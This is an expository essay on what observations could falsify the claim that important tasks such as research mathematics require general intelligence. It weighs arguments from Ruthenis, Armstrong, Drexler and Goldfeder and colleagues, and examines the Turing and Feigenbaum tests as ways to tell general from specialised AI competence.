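# What would falsify the strong general intelligence hypothesis? Tests that separate general from domain-specific AI competence

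## What does the strong general intelligence hypothesis claim?

The strong general intelligence hypothesis is the claim that only a system with general intelligence can do certain important tasks, such as original scientific research, with any feasible amount of time, data and computing power. If this is true, no amount of engineering effort will produce a specialised program that can do those tasks. The people who defend this view mostly argue for it without naming it. Some of them work on AI safety, where the question matters because there would be less reason to build the general systems that safety researchers worry about if narrow tools could do the valuable work.

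Thane Ruthenis (2023) stated the view bluntly in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that an AI research assistant will either be an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or contribute no novel results, with "nothing in-between".

An older, more technical idea is the AI-complete problem, one that would take the whole of intelligence to solve. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness*, defined the idea formally, using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, as a model. Roughly, a problem is AI-complete if humans can solve it and a computer can efficiently translate every other problem humans can solve into it. Yampolskiy argued that the Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human, is AI-complete. A machine that could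 pass the test without restriction could then solve all those other problems once they were translated. The strong hypothesis is broader, since its defenders also apply it to engineering and new mathematics without offering any such translation.

### General intelligence and specialised systems

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of domains, including ones that nothing in the system's design or training prepared it for. Humans are the standard example. Beavers build dams and bees build combs by instinct. Humans have no instinct for hydraulics or tax law but can learn both, while chimpanzees can learn neither, even though they share most of our DNA.

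A specialised system is competent in one domain or a few, and its engineers must rebuild or retrain it before it can work in another. For example, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, searched through legal moves on a Go board and could not even accept a question about draughts. Lee could have learned draughts in an afternoon. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, people usually treat humans as the textbook case of generality and count a system that succeeds only in a narrow range as subhuman, even if it excels there.

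The definition concerns range and learning, so a general system can make mistakes and need not be especially strong. For example, no human can recover a text from the output of a good cryptographic hash function (a procedure that turns text into a short code designed to be hard to reverse), but few people would take this as evidence against human generality. A machine could likewise be general and still perform worse than human experts in most fields.

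### A version that an observation could refute

An observation falsifies a claim if it shows the claim to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could falsify it. *Science as Falsification* (Popper, 1963) contrasts Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could look for this shift during the eclipse of 1919, and its absence would have refuted the theory. An Adlerian, however, could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. Popper could think of no behaviour that would count against Adler's theory.

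"Some important tasks need general intelligence" has a similar weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the logic with swans and unicorns: one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of failed searches refutes "unicorns exist". A claim that some task or other needs general intelligence is of the unicorn kind. Suppose a specialised system does a task that people had thought beyond it. The defender can reply that the task which really needs generality is a different one, and can go on replying for as long as there are tasks left. A testable version has to name them:

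> If a system S does at least one task T on a named list to a stated standard, within a stated resource budget, then S has general intelligence.

Under the strong general intelligence hypothesis, any system that does at least one task on the list, to the standard and within the budget, is general. A single system that does so without being general is enough to refute the hypothesis. A defender may then shorten the list, but that means admitting that the original list was wrong.

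The hypothesis includes a standard because "does mathematics" could mean doing school exercises or proving new theorems. It also includes a budget, because without one it would be false for a trivial reason.

A giant table could list a good next thing to say for every possible conversation so far. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that such a table would be finite if conversations had a maximum length. It could pass the Turing test without learning anything. But the table would be impractically large, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 words, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) makes the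 same point and adds that the table may also have to handle ungrammatical sentences, which a human would notice and respond to.

The trick also works for formal problems, which are stated in a precise language and have solutions a machine can check. A program can generate every string of symbols in order of length and pass each one to a proof checker. If a statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it. But a proof 1,000 symbols long, in an alphabet of 100 symbols, is one of 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. People who doubt that a specialised system can do research mathematics don't have this program in mind, and the budget excludes it.

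The budget must also apply to general systems. Ruthenis quotes a remark that "universal" algorithms can solve every problem in theory but need "computers bigger than the universe". Counting such an algorithm as an available general intelligence would make the comparison with specialised systems as unrealistic as the lookup table does.

A test of the hypothesis must also specify what counts as part of S. If a person chooses the problem, splits it into steps and repairs the results, then the system that did T includes a human, who is general, so the case cannot refute the hypothesis. But S must exclude the people who made it. If the intelligence of AlphaGo's designers counted as part of AlphaGo's, then by the same reasoning every artificial system would be general, and the hypothesis would be trivially true.

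### Existence, sufficiency and efficiency

Arguments about the hypothesis are often about a neighbouring question instead, such as whether general intelligence exists at all. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, say that it does not exist even in humans. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. Goldfeder and colleagues think evolution tuned people to a small set of tasks, and that we fail to notice the tasks outside it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that under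 real limits of time, memory and attention, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

If humans are not general, the hypothesis as formally stated is already false, because human mathematicians do one of the listed tasks, research mathematics, without being general. I doubt either camp would accept this refutation, and the problem is the meaning of "general". It has to mean "able to learn a very wide range of things". Goldfeder and colleagues agree that humans can do that, but they object to calling it general.

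Showing that a sharp threshold of generality exists would not show that an AI must cross it to make new discoveries. In the comments under Ruthenis's essay, a critic who doubted that there is such a threshold asked what one would expect to observe if there were none. Ruthenis answered that animal minds would be more varied and the world harder for humans to understand. Octopuses, for instance, would often carry out successful plans that no human could make sense of. This is a proper answer, because people could have observed these things and did not. The critic was unpersuaded, and thought that language and accumulated culture explain why humans understand so much. Either way, the exchange concerns whether humans have crossed a threshold. Even if they have, a program that has not could still discover new drugs.

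Sufficiency is the converse claim that if S is general, then S can do T. This is doubtful for hard tasks, since many people are general and will never prove a new theorem, and the strong hypothesis does not depend on it. Ruthenis explicitly allows for a "weak" AGI, in which the general machinery exists but has little computing power and usually gives way to fixed habits. Such a machine could fail every task on the list without contradicting the necessity claim.

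The efficiency claim is easier to mistake for the strong hypothesis. Under this claim, building a general system is the cheapest or fastest way to do an important task, though not the only way. Suppose a company could design drugs with either a general model or a specialised tool that works equally well but costs fifty times as much to develop. The efficiency claim is then true, but the strong hypothesis is false if drug design is on the list and the more expensive tool fits the budget.

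Critics of generality mostly dispute its efficiency. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system which concentrates its resources on one task will usually beat a system that spreads them over many. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility that generalists might perform very poorly compared with specialists, as well as the counterargument that one could build a good generalist by networking specialists together. A believer in the strong hypothesis could accept everything about AlphaFold and answer that protein folding is not among the tasks the hypothesis covers.

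The strong hypothesis amounts to an extreme version of the efficiency claim, in which domain-specific systems cost more than any feasible budget. Anyone who can choose the budget afterwards can therefore turn one claim into the other. If they set it low enough, it rules out the drug company's more expensive tool and general intelligence looks necessary.

### The four possible outcomes

A given system either does a given task on the list or does not, and it is either general or not.

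| | S is general | S is not general |
|---|---|---|
| **S does T** | Consistent with the hypothesis | **Refutes the hypothesis** |
| **S does not do T** | Consistent; counts against sufficiency | Consistent |

Only the top right cell would refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts the result in the bottom right cell, but we would also expect that result if the task were simply very hard. Decades of failure by specialised systems would lend the hypothesis some support if capable people had tried seriously to make them succeed, but would mean very little if nobody had tried. Even a positive result would not settle the matter. Popper (1959) held in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that passing a test supports a theory only for the time being, because a later test may still overthrow it.

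The top left cell causes the most confusion. When a general system does T, that shows only that generality did not prevent it, because a specialised system might also be able to do T without generality. If the general system is the first to do T, after specialised ones have tried and failed, that is better evidence that T needs generality, but it supports the efficiency claim at least as well as the strong one.

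The psychologist Peter Wason turned this logic into a puzzle in 1966. Four cards each have a number on one side and a colour on the other, and the visible faces show 3, 8, blue and red. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number is blue on the back? The answer is the 8 and the red card. Fewer than one in ten of Wason's subjects got it right. A common mistake is to turn over the blue card, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its other side.

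For the strong hypothesis, the 8 card represents a system that does a listed task, and the test is whether it is general. The red card represents a system known to be specialised, and the test is whether it can do a listed task. Testing a system known to be general is like turning over the blue card.

### How the claim can become empty

All this assumes that "does T" and "is general" are separate facts. If someone defines "general" as "able to do T", the hypothesis becomes "any system that does T is able to do T", and the top right cell stays empty whatever happens. One of Popper's ways to test a theory is to check, before looking at any evidence, whether it is tautological, meaning true because of its wording alone.

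Few people would define the word so crudely, but respectable definitions can come close. Goldfeder and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If the important task on the list is also to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, there is nothing left to test. They separate definitions based on what a system can already do from those based on what it can learn to do. A definition based on learning is much safer, because a tester can use tasks unrelated to T to check whether a system meets it.

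Broad tasks raise a milder form of the same problem. Running a hospital requires knowledge of medicine, accounting and employment law, so any system that can do it is already competent in several domains and close to being general. However, a set of specialised programs wired together might run the hospital but be unable to learn anything else, and that would refute the hypothesis.

Ruthenis argues that inventing a new field of mathematics requires a system to grasp and use abstractions it has never met, so any system that can do this has the basic machinery of general intelligence. That premise could be false, so the argument is substantive, but it becomes a definition if the only evidence that a system has the machinery is that it invented the field. Popper called this kind of move a "conventionalist stratagem", in which a theory's supporters reinterpret it after the fact so that a bad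 result no longer counts against it. His remedy was to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory, which here requires a measure of generality that does not rely on T. Ruthenis concedes that it is very difficult to tell from the outside whether an AI short of superintelligence is general. If it were impossible, nobody could ever place a system in the top right cell.

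## Why might important work need general intelligence, and why might it not?

Defenders of the strong hypothesis think that a single mechanism underlies all open-ended thinking, so engineers can't build the part that does original mathematics without building the rest. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that an AI that could engineer nanotechnology but not deceive anyone is as unlikely as one that could drive red cars but not blue ones. Critics think the mind is more like a set of separate abilities, and that engineers can copy the ones they want without the others.

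### One mechanism for every domain

Ruthenis's main analogy comes from the theory of computation. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't reliably check whether the brackets in a formula match once they nest deeply enough, however many states it has. With an unlimited tape to write on, a machine can match brackets nested to any depth, and with the right rules this kind of machine can run any program. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is similar in that a system either has it or lacks it, and systems that lack it are fundamentally weaker.

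In Ruthenis's account, humans have general intelligence because we can form a mental model of anything that mathematics can describe. We handle complexity by treating many things as one, so a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. The new object follows different rules from its parts, as a ball does from its particles, and we can learn those rules too. Our working memory is limited, but pen and paper help, so Ruthenis thinks it limits how much we can model at once and not what kinds of things we can model.

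Ruthenis also argues that any capable agent would need this ability. No agent can model the whole world it lives in in full detail, so it has to work with summaries, and it cannot know in advance what rules the next summary will follow. Mastering particle physics, for example, does not teach someone geopolitics. An agent that could handle only certain kinds of object would eventually meet one it could not model.

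The critic in the comments under the essay objected that general-purpose computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that programmers have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without producing anything like a human mind. Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness supplies only the ability to build new models, and that general intelligence also needs a way of planning that can use any new model immediately, without trial and error. Suppose you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, and someone explained the rules and gave you an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. You would work out from the rules that the centre square is valuable, before playing even one game in your head.

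This reply deals with the objection but weakens the analogy. Mathematicians can prove that some machines are Turing-complete and others are not, but nobody has proved anything comparable about planning. The line between the two kinds of machine is also sharp only if we ignore time and memory, and we can't ignore them here because the strong hypothesis includes a budget. Two planners might both be able to use any new concept in principle, but one might take an hour and the other a billion years, and there could be planners at every speed in between.

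Ruthenis's argument from the invention of new mathematical fields does not depend on the analogy. Different fields study objects that behave in drastically different ways. Whole numbers have little in common with the stretchable shapes of topology, so old tricks will not be enough for a new field. A system that can invent a new field should be able to cope with any other domain, because each is just another set of unfamiliar objects with their own rules. Physics and engineering also require knowledge about the real world, but the system can acquire it with the machinery it already has. Ruthenis concludes that there are no real "domains" in which general intelligence could specialise.

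Ruthenis's argument is weakest where it generalizes from mathematics to everything else. Mathematical objects differ greatly, but they all have exact definitions, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. Someone negotiating a contract has neither advantage. A system might learn to work with any exactly defined object and still be helpless with people who hide what they want. The variety within mathematics does not rule this out, so Ruthenis would have to show that the same machinery handles both.

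The argument also covers only the invention of new fields. Ruthenis dismisses a system that cannot do this as "not much use", but many mathematicians would welcome a program that proved hard theorems in existing fields. The strong hypothesis is therefore easier to defend if its list of tasks includes "invent a new field of mathematics" than if it includes "prove an important open conjecture".

### What human versatility shows

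A less abstract argument starts from what humans have done. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* is part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. It points out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles underwater, but the falcon would drown and the whale cannot fly. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, in vehicles we designed. Our distant ancestors rarely had to solve an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution cannot have given us an instinct for building moon rockets, and we must have learned how.

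This is good evidence that one general learner can master many domains that nothing prepared it for, but weaker evidence that each of those domains needs a general learner. An aeroplane, for example, flies without intelligence, although people needed a lot of it to design one. A defender of the strong hypothesis will say that the design work belongs on the list, rather than the flying, and can add that evolution has produced many specialised animals but none that designed an aircraft.

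An example on the same page explains how generality could be more than a convenience. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been and plan around traffic. A town with 1,000 addresses has almost half a million pairs of addresses, and Alice will never memorise a route for each. A system that faces more possible cases than it could feasibly memorise needs something like a map.

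Research is surely like this, since nobody can list in advance the situations a researcher will face. But a satellite navigation program also has a map, and it can only navigate. Beth's method is general across routes, but not necessarily across domains. Similarly, a specialised mathematics program could understand mathematics deeply and flexibly but understand nothing else. Ruthenis has to rule out this possibility, and the example of Alice and Beth does not do so.

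The book's online resources also differ from Ruthenis in treating generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. AlphaGo's successors used similar methods to break records in both chess and Go, and to play Atari video games. They could not drive to a shop to buy milk, but they were more general than Deep Blue. If generality comes in degrees, defenders of the strong hypothesis have to state how much of it each task needs. Otherwise they could call the same program general when it succeeds at a listed task and narrow when it fails an unrelated one.

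### When a lopsided mind is the better buy

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the common assumption that one of the best ways to achieve a goal in some domain is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. Armstrong still thought that general intelligence was possible and was the most worrying kind of AI. But Armstrong argued that humans are a poor example of generality, because we would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computer program picked at random would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do this, so it shouldn't count against humans.

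The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that if specialised minds generally worked better, evolution should already have filled the world's ecological and economic niches with species of specialised intelligence, but instead one species has moved into all of them by learning. A further comment in the thread added that humans can specialise in hundreds or thousands of domains, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced a specialist.

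The economic half of this reply is weak because there were no jobs for chemical engineers until humans created a chemical industry, so evolution has had a couple of centuries at most to produce a rival. The ecological half is better, because animals had millions of years to become expert at living in the Arctic or hunting mammoths before humans arrived and learned to do both. But evolution works only through small changes to living bodies, without foresight, so a specialist that never evolved might still be easy for an engineer to build, such as a chess program.

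Armstrong built the reply into a small model in which an intelligence has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. Its effort is how much time and money it takes to build, and its power is how well it does against other intelligences. To reflect Dai's point, power is the product of the three abilities, so a mind with 100 in one ability and 0 in the others has no power. Armstrong then supposes that three quite different designs take equal effort.

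| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided design has the most power, even though, under the formula, weakness in any ability reduces power. This result comes entirely from the assumption that each point takes much less effort when all the points go into one ability. That is why the abilities add up to 110 in the last row but only 30 in the first. If every point took the same effort, a builder with 110 points would spread them evenly and get a power of about 49,000.

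Armstrong offers reasons why the assumption might be true. High social intelligence might be fairly easy to build but delicate, so that adding spatial ability to the same system disrupts it. Or an AI might find it easier to improve itself within a narrow domain. The model also depends on specialists being hard to combine. Armstrong supposes that combining a (100, 5, 5) mind with a (5, 100, 5) mind gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either mind has alone. If the two could share their strengths perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

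Armstrong concludes that the most effective AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one domain. This is an argument about efficiency, and a defender of the strong hypothesis can accept it. If a task requires a score of at least 10 in every ability, only the balanced design can do it, even though that design has the least power of the three. According to the strong hypothesis, research has such minimum requirements across a very wide range of abilities, and we can't find out whether it does by multiplying scores together.

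One commenter noted that a purely narrow tool and the person using it together form Armstrong's lopsided mind, because the person supplies the minimum of every other ability. The pair might be very effective, but its success would not refute the strong hypothesis because it includes a human.

### Many specialised services

Armstrong's model assumes that specialists combine badly. The engineer Eric Drexler argued the opposite in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a future in which AI consists of a growing collection of services, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every competence. When a customer wants a new service, other services find out what the customer needs, then design, test and improve a system that provides it. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services.

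Companies already divide work among specialists. A chemical manufacturer employs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers. They can train separately because a chemist needs to know very little accounting, and the managers who coordinate them don't need most of their specialist knowledge. Drexler thinks the advantages of dividing labour are just as strong for machines, and gives an example from machine translation. Engineers built a translation system with thousands of small, identical networks and a component that passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles.

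Drexler does not simply reject the strong hypothesis. Drexler considers the full collection of AI services to be generally intelligent, and writes that the "C" in CAIS, the model's abbreviation, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. Drexler and people like Ruthenis disagree about whether the generality has to be in a single agent.

Whether this falsifies the hypothesis depends on which part of the collection does the task. Suppose the development services build a theorem prover that proves an important conjecture by itself and can do nothing else. The strong hypothesis would then be false, because the prover alone did the task. The services that built it don't count as part of the system, just as AlphaGo's developers don't count as part of AlphaGo. But if the prover keeps getting stuck and needs new tools from the development services throughout the proof, those services are part of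 the system that does the task, and that system is general.

Drexler also separates what a system knows from what it can do. A translation service might benefit from knowing psychology, history and geophysics, because it translates texts about those subjects, but it could still use that knowledge only to translate. Finding that a system knows about many subjects therefore doesn't show that it is general.

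Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler compared the report with what had happened since. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology, the large language model, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the report's argument that packing many abilities into one agent would add great complexity. Developers still adapted the models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and Drexler concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization." If that is right, building a generalist first may be the most efficient way to get a good specialist. This would support the efficiency claim but leave the strong one undecided, because a less efficient route might lead to the same specialist.

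### Does mathematics guarantee that specialists win?

Goldfeder and colleagues go further than Drexler and argue that specialists have an advantage in principle. They think an AI that must fold both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at proteins than one that only folds proteins, unless it contains a protein specialist. They base part of their case on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These theorems cover search methods, which try out candidates to find a good one. Averaged over every possible problem, all search methods do only as well as picking candidates at random.

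For example, imagine four closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a coin, which makes 16 possible arrangements. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right will find a coin in the first box in 8 of the 16 arrangements, within two boxes in 12, and within three boxes in 14. The numbers are the same for someone who starts from the right, or who chooses each box based on what was in the last, because what is in one box gives no information about the others.

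Suppose that whoever hides the coins always fills the boxes from the right. Only five arrangements are then possible, from no coins to four. A method that opens the rightmost box first finds a coin on its first try in four of the five, compared with one of the five for a method that opens the leftmost box first. When the problems have a pattern like this, the theorem no longer applies, and one method can beat the others. The theorem holds exactly when shuffling the candidates doesn't change how likely each problem is.

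The usual reply to people who use the theorems against general intelligence is that the real world is full of patterns, while nearly all the problems in the average are patternless noise that nobody will ever need to solve. Armstrong, who was otherwise looking for reasons to doubt generality, called the theorems uninteresting on these grounds, since we want an intelligence that does well in most environments, not necessarily all of them. The theorems also apply to specialized methods, so one designed for proteins does no better than chance when averaged over every possible problem. It does well on proteins because they have patterns it can exploit, and a general method could do well across many domains if those domains shared patterns.

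The theorems do count against defining general intelligence as being good at everything computable, and Goldfeder and colleagues use them partly to make this argument. The strong hypothesis requires competence only across a very wide range of domains, so the argument does not affect it.

Their other argument, that a system does best to concentrate its limited resources, would be decisive if learning one task never helped with another. But they note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and does harm when they compete for the same capacity. So a generalist may lose to a specialist in some domains and win in others, and we can only find out which by experiment.

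If specialists could match generalists at every task, the strong hypothesis would be false, because that would include research mathematics. Ruthenis would answer that research mathematics only looks like a single task, and that anyone who tried to build the specialist would have to build a generalist's other abilities too. The two sides disagree about whether the work on the list has one stable set of patterns to exploit, as protein folding does, or whether researchers doing it keep encountering new ones.

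Goldfeder and colleagues are also less hostile to generality than their title suggests. They want the field to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system would be general by the definition used here, and it would work by specializing in one task after another.

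### Compact, ensemble and adaptable minds

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two models of how a general mind might work. In the compact model, a single efficient method works for most real problems, and an improvement in one domain carries over to others. In the ensemble model, no such method exists, and a general mind consists of many narrow methods and something that selects and coordinates them. Getting better at one kind of prediction then does little to improve the others.

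The essay tentatively favours the ensemble model, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave adults unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise other objects, and a much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares faces. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. These findings would be surprising if the brain had one general method for recognising things. On the other hand, people born blind use their visual cortex to read braille, so at least some of the brain's machinery can take on work it did not evolve for.

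A commenter objected that there are three possibilities: a mind might use one process for everything, have a fixed set of specialised processes, or generate new specialised ones as needed. The essay's author replied that the ensemble model was meant to describe a mind that generates new processes, and doubted that a fixed set could ever be enough, since there are too many kinds of problem. Years before, a commenter on Armstrong's essay had similarly suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a module for acquiring skills.

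If all thinking uses one compact method, then nobody can isolate a part that does mathematics, and Ruthenis is close to right. If a mind is a fixed set of tools, an engineer can copy one and ignore the others, and the strong hypothesis looks false. If a mind makes its own tools, whether general intelligence is needed depends on the task. A chess player's trained intuition is a finished tool, and a program can have the equivalent without being able to learn anything else. But inventing a new field of mathematics requires tools that don't exist yet, so a system must be able to make them.

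Even then, the part that makes the tools might work only within mathematics, so a machine could be excellent at inventing mathematical methods and unable to invent any other kind. The commenter thought humans lie between the two extremes, able to generate new processes but worse at it the further a task is from anything we already do.

The no-free-lunch theorems are relevant here too, because the essay suggests that the more pattern the world contains, the more likely it is that one compact method can exploit it. The same commenter also doubted this. In a search for the highest point in a landscape, a single broad hill covered in random bumps has little pattern beyond its overall shape, and one simple method is the best anyone can do. A flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes has much more pattern to exploit, but only for someone who learns where each spike is. So even if we know that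 the world has patterns, we still don't know whether one method can exploit them all.

### What would the world look like without a threshold?

The critic who asked Ruthenis what the world would look like without a threshold of generality also asked what we would expect to see if there were a threshold, but one so low that the simple neural networks of 1995 had already crossed it.

Ruthenis answered that people would have discovered the general algorithm by hand. Calculators, sorting programs and image recognition software would all use it, since it would be simple, efficient and useful for everything. Symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning themselves, would have succeeded last century. Ruthenis thinks simple systems never develop general intelligence because it is worth having only when it works on top of a complicated model of the world and a large stock of learned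 habits.

The critic responded that symbolic AI did succeed. It gave us programming languages, planning algorithms, proof assistants and computer algebra, and people stopped calling these things AI once they worked. Different abilities turned out to need different algorithms, as one would expect if no master algorithm existed. The critic also denied that a general algorithm would be efficient. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by considering every computable model of its surroundings, is as general as anything could be, but practical approximations to it have not brought gains to match its generality.

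The critic still attributed human success to language and accumulated culture, and thought that other animals learn and plan much as we do. Ruthenis replied that no species could have language and culture without general intelligence, so the two explanations are equivalent. This makes the dispute very hard to settle by looking at animals, since both sides expect one species with science and many without. Ruthenis said that they might make no further progress without mathematical models and experiments.

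Another commenter proposed such an experiment. Ruthenis held that the language models of 2023 only recombined what they had learned in training and had no fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. The commenter predicted that a good test would find a modest amount of it, and that the amount would rise smoothly in later models rather than jump from nothing to the human level. People can test this prediction on machines.

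### What each side predicts

- Ruthenis's view implies that any system that invents a new field of mathematics will also be able to learn unrelated subjects for which nobody prepared it, and that research assistants without general intelligence will produce nothing novel.
- If Armstrong's assumptions about effort hold, the first systems to do important work will be very strong in one domain and weak in most others, and joining two of them together will gain little.
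- Drexler's model predicts that coordinated specialists will cover more and more important tasks, and that a single general agent will offer nothing they cannot.
- Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that trains for one task to beat a system with the same resources that trains for many unrelated ones.
- With a compact mind, an improvement in one domain should raise performance in others straight away. With a mind that makes its own specialised tools, it may only speed up the learning of new domains, and with a fixed set of tools it should do neither.

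## What would it show if a system solved formal problems but failed a Turing or Feigenbaum test?

Ruthenis and the critics of generality expect different kinds of machine to succeed, but nobody can score their predictions without some way of telling whether a given machine is general. The paired test is one attempt. It looks for a system that solves hard formal problems and yet fails a test of conversation or expertise that a general intelligence ought to pass. As an argument, it runs:

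1. System S proves an important theorem, which is a task on the list.
2. S fails a Turing test or a Feigenbaum test.
3. Any system with general intelligence would pass that test.
4. Therefore S is not general, and proving important theorems does not require general intelligence.

If the premises are true, the strong hypothesis is false for any list that includes such theorems. A proof checker can confirm the first premise, and a panel of judges can supply the second. The third is needed to infer from S's failure that S is not general, and no experiment on S alone can establish it.

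The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti think failing the Turing test disqualifies an AI from being intelligent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing himself thought that doing well in the test was enough to show thinking, but recognised that an intelligent machine might do badly.

### Turing's imitation game

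In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator who has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version researchers usually treat as standard, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person at the same time, both try to seem human, and the judge decides which one is the person.

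Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a prediction and not a pass mark, although people often describe it as one. Researchers now more commonly say that a machine passes if judges identify the human no more often than they would by guessing.

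Turing admitted, in a passage quoted in lecture notes from RPI, that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking but which is very different" from what a person does. He replied that this need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. That reply works when the test is used to detect intelligence. But the paired test uses it to detect the absence of general intelligence, and there the objection remains serious, because a machine might fail only because it thinks differently from a person.

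### Feigenbaum's test for elite scientists

A Turing test judge can bring up anything people talk about, so a machine needs broad knowledge to pass. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Edward Feigenbaum proposed a variant that would instead measure depth of reasoning, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me". Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that use a large store of specialist knowledge to solve problems in one field, and he wrote that none of them would pass Turing's test.

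In a Feigenbaum test, the organisers choose three fields of natural science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the computer plays against an elite practitioner who belongs to the US National Academy. Another member from the same field judges the game without knowing which player is which. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of members, and can agree beforehand that everyone will use the field's technical jargon, so that the computer does not need a full command of natural language. The computer succeeds if one of the three judges cannot reliably tell it from the human.

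Feigenbaum introduced the proposal with an imaginary machine that is as good as Einstein at creating physical theories but very poor at handling ordinary language. This is just the kind of machine that someone running the paired test hopes to find. A Turing test judge, who has to combine every dimension of intelligence into a single verdict, would recognize it as a machine at once. But it might well pass a Feigenbaum test in physics, where the rules allow it to keep to jargon. So it matters a great deal which of the two tests the second premise refers to.

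Feigenbaum also considered an "ultraintelligent" computer, one that offers theories and solutions no human has reached. He remarked that such a machine would, paradoxically, be easy to tell from the elite human. It would therefore fail the test because it outperformed the human.

For the Feigenbaum test, the third premise is false even for humans, because nearly all of them would fail. A novelist could not pass for an astrophysicist for long, and neither could most mathematicians, but all of them have general intelligence. Feigenbaum made a similar point by comparing Stanford's mathematics department with its medical school. The mathematicians were among the most powerful reasoners in the world, but in a medical emergency he would want to go to the medical school, because the doctors had the knowledge.

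Failing a Feigenbaum test can still be informative if the test covers the field in which the system excels. Suppose a program proves a deep theorem but cannot explain to a mathematician why the theorem matters or what to try next. That would show that finding proofs is separable from much of what mathematicians do. It would count against the view that one mechanism does all of it, but would not show whether the program could learn chemistry.

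### How many rounds does a judge need?

Feigenbaum's rule depends on whether a judge can choose "at better than chance level", and establishing this takes more rounds than one might expect. If a judge guesses in each of 20 rounds, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers, and 21,700 of them contain at least 15 right answers. The probability of getting 15 or more right by luck is therefore about 0.021, so 15 would be a reasonable threshold for calling a judge reliable.

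Now suppose the judge can tell the machine from the human, but only well enough to be right 60% of the time. This judge would reach 15 out of 20 only about 13% of the time. In the other 87% of cases, the organisers would wrongly announce that the judge could not tell the two apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 160 rounds, which would take up a lot of a National Academy member's time.

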